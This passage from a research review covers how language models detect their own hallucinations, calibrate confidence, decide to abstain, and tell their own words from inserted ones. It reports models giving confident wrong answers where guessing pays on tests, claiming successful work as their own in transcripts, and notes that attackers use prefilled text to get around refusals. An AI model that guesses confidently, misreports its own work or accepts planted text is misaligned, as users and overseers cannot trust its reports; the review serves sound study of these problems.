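Reasoning helped GPT-3.5 Turbo catch many more false sentences, but it also caused more false alarms. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of true sentences when it answered immediately and 11% after reasoning. Its overall accuracy still rose from 59.0% to 73.5%.

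False alarms might be a more serious problem in use than in the test, where half of the sentences were false. If only 100 of 1,000 sentences were false, the model would, at the same rates, catch 58 of them and wrongly flag about 101 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be mistaken.

The headline result, that GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 58.2% of "its own hallucinations", is also limited because the model had written these false sentences on request. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the false phrase and had the model fill the gap, it produced the same phrase only 3.17% of the time. That is more than the 0.775% they expected by chance, but it means the model would not normally make most of these errors. They may have been easier to catch than its real errors, since Gemma 3 27B was better at rejecting wrong answers that researchers supplied than its own wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo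 is also several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also tended to catch more when the people, places or things in the sentence were popular on Wikipedia. One would expect this if the check depends on recalling a conflicting fact, because the model must have learned that fact first.

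### Rating the alternatives

A model's confidence in an answer means less if it would be just as confident in a different one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. It might be 60% confident that Kang was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that it was 1990. Kang can't have been born in both years, so the two figures should not add up to more than 100%.

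They suggest that models are suggestible, in the sense that merely reading a claim in the prompt makes a model more likely to accept it, especially when it knows little about the subject. To correct for this, they have the model generate alternative answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. They then calculate:

adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence)

In the example, the total is 1.2, so the confidence in 1980 falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the model also gave 0.6 to each of two other years, the total would be 2.4 and the adjusted confidence 0.25. If it gave 0.9 to its answer and 0.05 to the only alternative, the total would be below 1 and the confidence would stay at 0.9. A second model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't conflict with the answer.

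The alternatives need separate prompts because a model given all of them together can make its ratings add up to 100% by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. When Qwen3-8B listed several guesses with a confidence for each in one reply, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.604, compared with 0.853 with the adjustment.

The full method averages the adjusted confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original. The table compares its AUROC with those of three simpler scores.

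| Model and questions | Rating of the answer alone | Agreement among samples | Probability of the answer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.764 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.762 |

For the two larger models, the probability of the answer did slightly better than the full method. These figures also depend on access to token probabilities. Without them, the full method's AUROC fell to 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is worse than measuring agreement. It still had a lower calibration error than agreement, so it may be more useful for estimating how often a model is right than for finding which answers are wrong.

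This check is more like a person discounting a feeling of familiarity after noticing that every option seems familiar than like recall-to-reject. The alternatives do conflict with the answer, as in recall-to-reject, but the model has not recalled that any of them is true. It has only shown that it would accept them too, which is a reason to distrust its ratings but not to think the answer false. The check can't help much with a firm misconception, where the model is confident in one wrong answer and rejects all the others.

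### Longer reasoning and self-assessment

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can check a claim without a separate prompt. This often makes their answers more accurate, but it doesn't reliably make them better at judging whether those answers are correct.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 and found that they often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reason at three levels of effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did.

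On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made them more confident. The calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Mei and colleagues note that people also tend to become more confident when they have longer to think, even if they don't change their answer.

They also gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the request was neutral, the average calibration error rose slightly. Asking the copy to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

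Calibration error partly reflects how often a model is right, so these results don't show whether reasoning makes wrong answers harder to pick out. Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this in five experiments with 17 models, reported in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*. Larger models reasoned better but were not consistently better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest models did this best.

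Sha and colleagues attribute the effect to the reasoning itself, since long and predictable reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment worse. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models also became worse at judging their answers, which is fairly good evidence that model size is not the only cause. Another explanation might be that strong models make fewer obvious errors, so the ones that remain are hard to spot.

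Results from more recent models are mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems. Confidence was often more accurate afterwards. But on logic problems, the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.767 to 0.695 and its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. On TriviaQA, solving the problem made less difference to calibration. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes another study in which reasoning models predicted their own success at a task no better than other models did.

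Reasoning probably helps only when it produces new evidence. Working through a mathematics problem creates steps that the model can check, and Qwen2.5-7B judged its chances on such problems much better when it was given its full reasoning. If a model has never learned an obscure fact, thinking for longer can only produce more arguments for a guess. The drop on logic problems doesn't fit this pattern, though, since those problems also have steps to check.

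Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning, such as "wait, I'm not sure", are not a reliable warning of a wrong answer either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think before answering made them correct themselves and acknowledge uncertainty more often. But acknowledging uncertainty was often unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and was sometimes associated with fewer correct answers.

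### Checks that use a search engine

All of these checks rely on the model's own weights. They can recover something the model learned but did not use, and they can reveal that its answers are unstable. They can't supply a fact it never learned, and they may repeat a misconception it did learn.

A search engine can supply new evidence. In the study of invented references, Bing agreed almost perfectly with the experts about which titles were real, while the best single question to GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.887. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who only wants to catch false references would do better to look them up in a publication index.

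Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a large benefit from search on a different task. They gave models sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked how much confidence the scientists had assigned to each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label for 48.7% of the sentences without search and 89.3% with it. Longer reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash less and less, and eventually made its results worse.

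The comparison probably exaggerates how much search improves judgement. The IPCC reports are public and print the confidence level after each sentence, so a model with search could look up the answer. The models were also judging the scientists' confidence, not their own.

Search can check an answer, but it isn't metamemory, because the evidence comes from outside the model. The man who remembered people calling to commiserate with him similarly relied on outside evidence when he asked them whether they had called. For a model with search, metamemory would mean recognising which of its answers it needs to look up.

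## Why models answer despite internal signs of ignorance

When a model has a signal that its answer may be wrong, it still has to act on that signal, for example by declining, hedging or searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to do so when it explained invented terms that it could reject if asked directly. Studies suggest that confidence affects whether models answer, but often too weakly to prevent many errors. Common tests also give developers a reason to prefer models that guess.

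### The preference before the first word

Before a model writes anything, it has a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come first. Some tokens usually begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and the others usually begin an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, researchers at RMIT University and elsewhere compared these groups by calculating a commit-abstain margin:

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

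A positive margin favours answering. Qwen 3.5 4B answered one unanswerable question with a margin of 3.25, meaning its top answering token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token.

The researchers tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families on three sets of questions that include unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, some are about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some depend on several documents, one of which is missing. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

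The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had considerable information about which questions they could answer. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The models made the opposite mistake about as often, since the margin favoured abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions. Their errors on these tests therefore did not come only from a bias toward answering.

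### An early push and a late correction

Each attention head and MLP part adds its output to the model's hidden state, so the margin is approximately a sum:

margin = constant + Σ (contribution of each component)

The researchers gave each component an adjustable gate to find which ones matter. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to either open or close every gate. They labelled a component as favouring answers if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as favouring abstention if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. In the median model, 5.2% of components met one of these conditions.

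The components that favour answering tend to come earlier than those that favour abstention. By about two thirds of the way through the layers, more than twice as many of them had appeared, though the numbers were nearly equal by the last layers. Even when a model abstained, the contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, then turned sharply towards abstention. When it wrongly answered, they favoured answering for longer, and the later shift towards abstention was too small to change the outcome.

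The researchers checked these roles by amplifying the components up to three times:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Those favouring answers | 42% | 21% |
| Those favouring abstention | 20% | 42% |

Amplifying either the answering components or the abstention components mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Much stronger amplification of the answering components nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention components even to 1,000 times their normal strength did not eliminate answers to unanswerable ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the late correction is inherently weak. However, changes that large are far outside a model's normal operation, which was also a problem with steering the features for unknown names.

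Surprisingly, removing the answering components made the models answer more unanswerable questions and lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. These components therefore push towards an answer and also carry much of the information about whether the question has one, which makes the contrast between an early push and a late correction less clear.

### Reading the signal from outside

The researchers then trained a small classifier on these components' contributions to decide whether the model should answer. It decided correctly on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did. A similar classifier using randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. An existing method that reads whole hidden states reached about 79%, which suggests that much of the same information is available elsewhere in the model.

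Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, the published figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. On two sets of questions that the classifier had not trained on, it outperformed the margin by 6.9 points.

The classifier shows that a model contains information it does not fully use, but it does not change the model. Researchers also trained the classifier on questions they had labelled as answerable or not, and the model never received those labels.

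These tests are also only indirectly relevant to false recollections. A signal that a question is unanswerable would not reveal an error such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because that question has an answer. The researchers explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their account.

### Whether confidence affects the decision

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

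GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, based on token probabilities, predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B also abstained more when they were less confident.

Abstaining raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers only to 69.1%, although its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of similar questions. A rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores suggests GPT-4o would have been right more than 90% of the time if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident. It therefore seems to have had a good signal of whether it was right, but to have made limited use of that signal when deciding whether to answer.

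Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B along a direction in its hidden states that distinguished high from low confidence. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This is good evidence that something in these hidden states controls abstention, but it may not be only confidence. The researchers found the direction by contrasting questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which this preference was weak. The direction could therefore include a preference for abstaining as well as doubt about the answer.

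Abstaining more often also improved Gemma's accuracy only slightly. It got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% when it answered only a third. The internal signal was itself weak, as the hidden state just before the answer separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model's abstentions followed its confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified.

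Confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers. This fits the earlier evidence that stated confidence comes partly from a separate evaluation.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when it was free to choose. Whether a model acts on its confidence depends on the model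 and on the wording of the request.

### Games borrowed from animal research

Animals can't say how confident they are, so researchers let them skip difficult trials and check whether they skip the ones they would fail. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this method for 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a simulated teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model with useful self-knowledge should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

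Many models did this to some extent. After controlling for visible features such as a question's topic and length, Ackerman found correlations of at most 0.3 between whether a model had answered a question correctly before and whether it chose to answer it in the game. The correlation between choosing to answer and the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities reached nearly 0.5. This second correlation is a fairer test of control because it measures whether the model used the signal it had, regardless of the signal's quality.

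The team usually benefited little or not at all. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate outscored what the stronger of the two would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate that had made no mistakes, and OpenAI's models were especially likely to answer questions themselves.

Models also relied on misleading features of the questions. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were associated with better performance.

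Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. Ackerman tells it that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, after allowing for the changes they made when told only that the answer had been lost.

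### Refusals that turn into answers

A model can also begin to decline and then answer anyway. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026), Kazei examined how three small models choose between declining and giving a confident wrong answer. Of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined 147.

All 147 questions the model declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind named a year. The model never declined a question about an obscure older fact, although it got two thirds of those wrong. It seems to have declined because of the date in the question rather than because it failed to find the answer in memory.

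Kazei then pushed the model's hidden state towards refusal just before the first token. On 30 questions the model had got wrong, the strongest push made every reply begin with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% of the replies ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same effect.

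The commit-abstain margin shows that the first token usually predicts whether a model will answer, but changing that token doesn't reliably change what follows. The effect also varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, shifting the hidden state by no more than its own magnitude turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, and a much larger shift raised this to 87%.

Pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had generally not been blocking correct ones. Kazei also searched for a feature that marked wrong answers in general and found none. The model seemed to produce wrong answers through its ordinary answering process, but without the relevant fact.

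This model seems to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default. Training probably explains some of the difference. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Its developers had trained Llama 3 models to refuse questions that the models answered confidently but wrongly. Kazei found no similar step in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

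### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because training and testing reward it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should give wrong answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays.

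Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is:

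p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. The model should then answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%. A guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average even with the 1-point penalty.

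In a later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that the great majority of popular tests grade answers as either right or wrong. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but a ranking by accuracy would still put it below o4-mini.

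This is strong evidence that the tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence about how much they cause it, because it doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if a model can estimate reasonably well how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 90% sure of an answer that is right 60% of the time will still give it, and will lose 0.6 points on average.

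### How often frontier models guess

Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then had each model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table gives percentages calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
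| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Three of the four models declined very few questions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third, but 45% of the answers it gave were still wrong. The check removed a large share of each model's errors but also some of its correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

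The models changed their behaviour when the researchers told them how the test would be scored, but not by enough. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, even when told the rule, and would have done better by declining every question.

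GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on a knowledge test by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to the website Live in the Future. That was the highest score on the test at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90%. This rate must be a share of the questions it did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 38% of all questions and declined only about 5%.

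These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and both tests use deliberately difficult questions, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The results still show that a model can answer more questions correctly than any earlier one, yet rarely decline to respond when it lacks the answer.

### What abstaining costs

In a summary of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept that models can abstain but argue that abstaining withholds too many right answers. In the studies they reviewed, confidence usually separated right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85.

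One simulation used a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. The 5% seems to mean 5 errors per 100 questions asked. If so, the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and decline the other 59 questions, and about one in eight of the answers it gave would still be wrong.

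With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95. A developer may therefore choose a model that guesses even if its confidence signal works fairly well.

Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty more often instead of either answering plainly or not answering. A model might say "I think it was 1980, but I'm not sure", which gives the user an answer and warns them to check it. This helps only if the wording reflects how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. If a model hedged every answer equally, users couldn't tell which ones to check.

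Under this proposal, a model only has to report its uncertainty, which is less demanding than recognising its errors. This would not help with a mistake the model makes every time, because it would give the wrong answer confidently. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can correct them.

### Asking for more caution

Developers can easily make a model decline more often by changing its instructions, but it won't necessarily decline the questions it would get wrong. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured this in 16 models. They let each model answer or decline, then required it to answer the questions it had declined. From the results they estimated what they call the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong.

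Telling models to be more or less cautious changed how often they declined to answer far more than it changed the index, which measures how well they chose which questions to decline. The index also depended more on a model's family than on its size. This suggests that instructions mainly move the threshold for answering, while training affects how well a model chooses.

### Training self-knowledge

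Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve that choice through training. They asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies:

| Factual answer | "Do you know the answer?" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2 |
| Right | No | 1 |
| Wrong | No | 1 |
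| Wrong | Yes | 0 |

The model can't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose and then correctly saying it doesn't know the answers, because a right answer always earns at least as much. A reward that depends on two separate conversations is hard to use with ordinary training methods. Park and colleagues therefore repeatedly made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better ones.

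They measured self-knowledge with a standard sensitivity score, *d′*:

d′ = z(share of right answers with "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with "yes")

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means chance performance, and a score of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 under the usual assumptions.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
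| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | – |

The small models ended up judging which answers they knew about as well as much larger models did, although they knew far fewer. Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other question sets, other languages and a prompt that allowed "I don't know". It also applied to fictional facts that a model had recently learned. In that test, the model learned the new facts before it was trained in self-knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the judgement would survive later learning, which was the problem in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

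A model can score near 1 and still make many mistakes. After training, Qwen2.5 7B got 27% of the questions it said it could answer wrong, down from 33%. Acting on such judgements could also lose many right answers. Published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training, imply that out of 1,000 questions, it would say it didn't know the answer to 178 but would get 146 of those right. Declining all 178 would prevent 32 of its 68 errors but lose the 146 right answers.

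The reward also depends only on whether an answer agrees with a separate claim to know it, not on whether the model declines to answer. Training LLaMA-3-8B directly to decline did little to stop its associated hallucinations.

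## How models tell their own words from a user's

Most of the false recollections discussed so far concern facts from a model's weights, but a model can also be wrong about the conversation in its context. For example, it might guess a customer's order number early in a long exchange and later treat it as one the customer provided. To catch that error, the model would need to distinguish its own words from the customer's.

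### Reality monitoring in people

Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring. People use it to distinguish what their own minds produced from what came from outside, as when they wonder whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981 that people judge by the kind of detail a memory contains. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined ones include more traces of the thinking that produced them.

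An idea that comes to mind without effort leaves few such traces, so people can mistake it for something they saw or heard. According to the activation-monitoring account, people make this mistake with the critical lures in the DRM task.

### Supplied words and self-generated words

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. The test used pairs of related words from DRM lists. On some trials the model received both words and had to repeat the second, while on others the second word was blank and the model had to generate one. It then labeled the second word "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

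In the first experiment, the models judged the source of each word straight after producing it, and they correctly identified all of their own words. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the word was still in the context. A model only had to check whether the prompt contained a word or a blank, which a very simple program could do. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model has anything like reality monitoring.

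The models did worse on supplied words, partly because they sometimes failed to copy them. When Gemma 3 12B had to do the whole task in one reply, it wrote a different word 63% of the time. In those cases, the question about the source has no clear answer, because the word in the reply was the model's own. But copying errors don't explain every mistake. When the researchers spread the task over four messages, Gemma 3 12B copied 90% of the words correctly but attributed only 54% of those to the right source.

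The second experiment added a delay. The models worked through 10 or 20 pairs, then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own.

This mostly reflects a bias toward answering "external" rather than a better memory for what the user said. The models gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. Most had a sensitivity (*d′*) close to 0, which is chance. One version of Gemma 3 27B called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a sensitivity of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. Under the usual assumptions, those scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.87.

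People also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they saw, although they usually tell the two apart at well above chance. Ranjan and colleagues think the models' advantage on supplied words fits Johnson and Raye's account. But that account explains how people tell the two sources apart, and most of these models could barely do this.

After the delay, without feedback, the models' confidence ratings were only 0.06 points higher on the six-point scale for right answers than for wrong ones. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was correct, ratings were 0.06 points lower for right answers than for wrong ones. Feedback also removed the bias on average, with 57% accuracy for both kinds of word, but its effects varied between models. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly better at judging the source, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, meaning it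 tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Gemma 3 12B began to answer wrongly more than half the time.

It is not obvious why the delay made the task so hard, since the pairs were part of the same conversation. The models may have had trouble finding the right pair among the others, as GPT-4.1 did when it studied 980 pairs of objects and locations. Or the earliest pairs may have been cut off. The researchers left the maximum context length at the default setting of the software that ran the models, and some conversations could have exceeded it. The good results for Llama 3.3 70B count against this explanation, but the default may not have been the same for every model.

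### Words that someone else put in a model's reply

In an ordinary chat, markers in the text show which messages came from the user and which from the model, so the model can tell who said something as long as the markers are accurate. They are misleading when a reply contains a prefill, which is text that someone else inserted as if the model had written it. Safety researchers use prefills to see how a model continues from a bad start, and attackers use them to get around refusals. A model that accepts a prefill as its own has a false recollection of having said it.

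Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when text they didn't write is presented as theirs. They collected harmless questions on which a model always had the same preference, such as independent video games over blockbusters. They inserted text that favoured the other option, and later asked the model whether its earlier words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, its answer or an earlier message. It never disowned text it had written. With the prompt that helped most, it noticed 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

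Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting an insertion. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 25% of cases when the inserted text was in its reasoning. It may not have recognised the text as foreign, because a model with a stable preference may return to it anyway. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, the model more often did the reverse, continuing in line with the inserted preference but saying afterwards that the text was not its own (28% of cases).

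Much of the evidence the models used was visible in the text, and a careful human reader could use it too. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much better at noticing it, probably because the style no longer matched their own. In transcripts of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in another model's messages.

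Claude Opus 4.6 did better in a test that replaced one of the assistant's messages in an existing conversation. When asked, it told replaced messages from originals with an AUROC of 0.80. But when models only had to continue such conversations, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Recomputing a reply or consulting an intention

The hidden states from just before a model replied might also give it evidence that no reader of the text has. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

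There are two ways it could have reached this answer:

- **Recomputing.** The model looks at the sentence again, works out what it would probably have said, and finds that "bread" is unlikely.
- **Consulting an earlier intention.** Before the reply began, the model's hidden states already represented what it was about to say. The model compares "bread" with that stored state and finds that they don't match.

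The second is possible because a model can use hidden states from earlier positions. Gemma 3 27B did this when it stated its confidence using an evaluation stored just after its answer.

To tell the two apart, Lindsey used concept injection, a form of steering. The first step is to find a direction for the concept. Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average state for the same request about other words:

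v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words)

Lindsey then added a multiple of *v* to the hidden states at the sentence before the inserted reply. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant to say "bread". It sometimes invented an explanation of how the sentence had made it think of bread.

Injecting the direction for an unrelated word had less effect, so the result was not just the model becoming more agreeable when disturbed. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence to check that the injection had not just overwritten the text.

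In the most important control, Lindsey changed the timing, injecting "bread" after the inserted reply, at the question about whether the model had meant it. This did not have a similar effect. If the injection worked by activating the concept of bread while the model judged the reply, injecting it at the question should have worked at least as well. The effect therefore depended on what the hidden states contained before the reply.

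This makes it unlikely that the model relied only on the words in the conversation, since those words were the same with and without the injection. It is weaker evidence that the model consulted an intention. The injection changed the model's representation of the sentence, so the model may have looked back at a sentence that now seemed related to bread and recomputed its likely reply from that. Lindsey acknowledges many possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention. The effect was stronger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in other Claude models, and it comes from an intervention that does not occur in normal use.

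### How models respond to text they wrote

G. and Lindsey reported in *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026) that models also behave differently when they continue their own text. Five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all the answers. Every model's next-token predictions had lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty, when it was processing its own answer than when it was processing another model's.

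The difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also depended on training. OLMo-3 32B did not show the effect before chat training, and after the first stage of that training it showed the effect only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply.

G. and Lindsey describe this as implicit recognition. Part of the explanation may be simpler, because a model's own text contains few surprising tokens (tokens to which the model assigns low probability). They found that unsurprising tokens make a model's next predictions more certain, and that shifting its hidden states towards low surprise has the same effect. This resembles fluency in people, where something easy to process seems familiar. A model could respond this way without representing who wrote the text.

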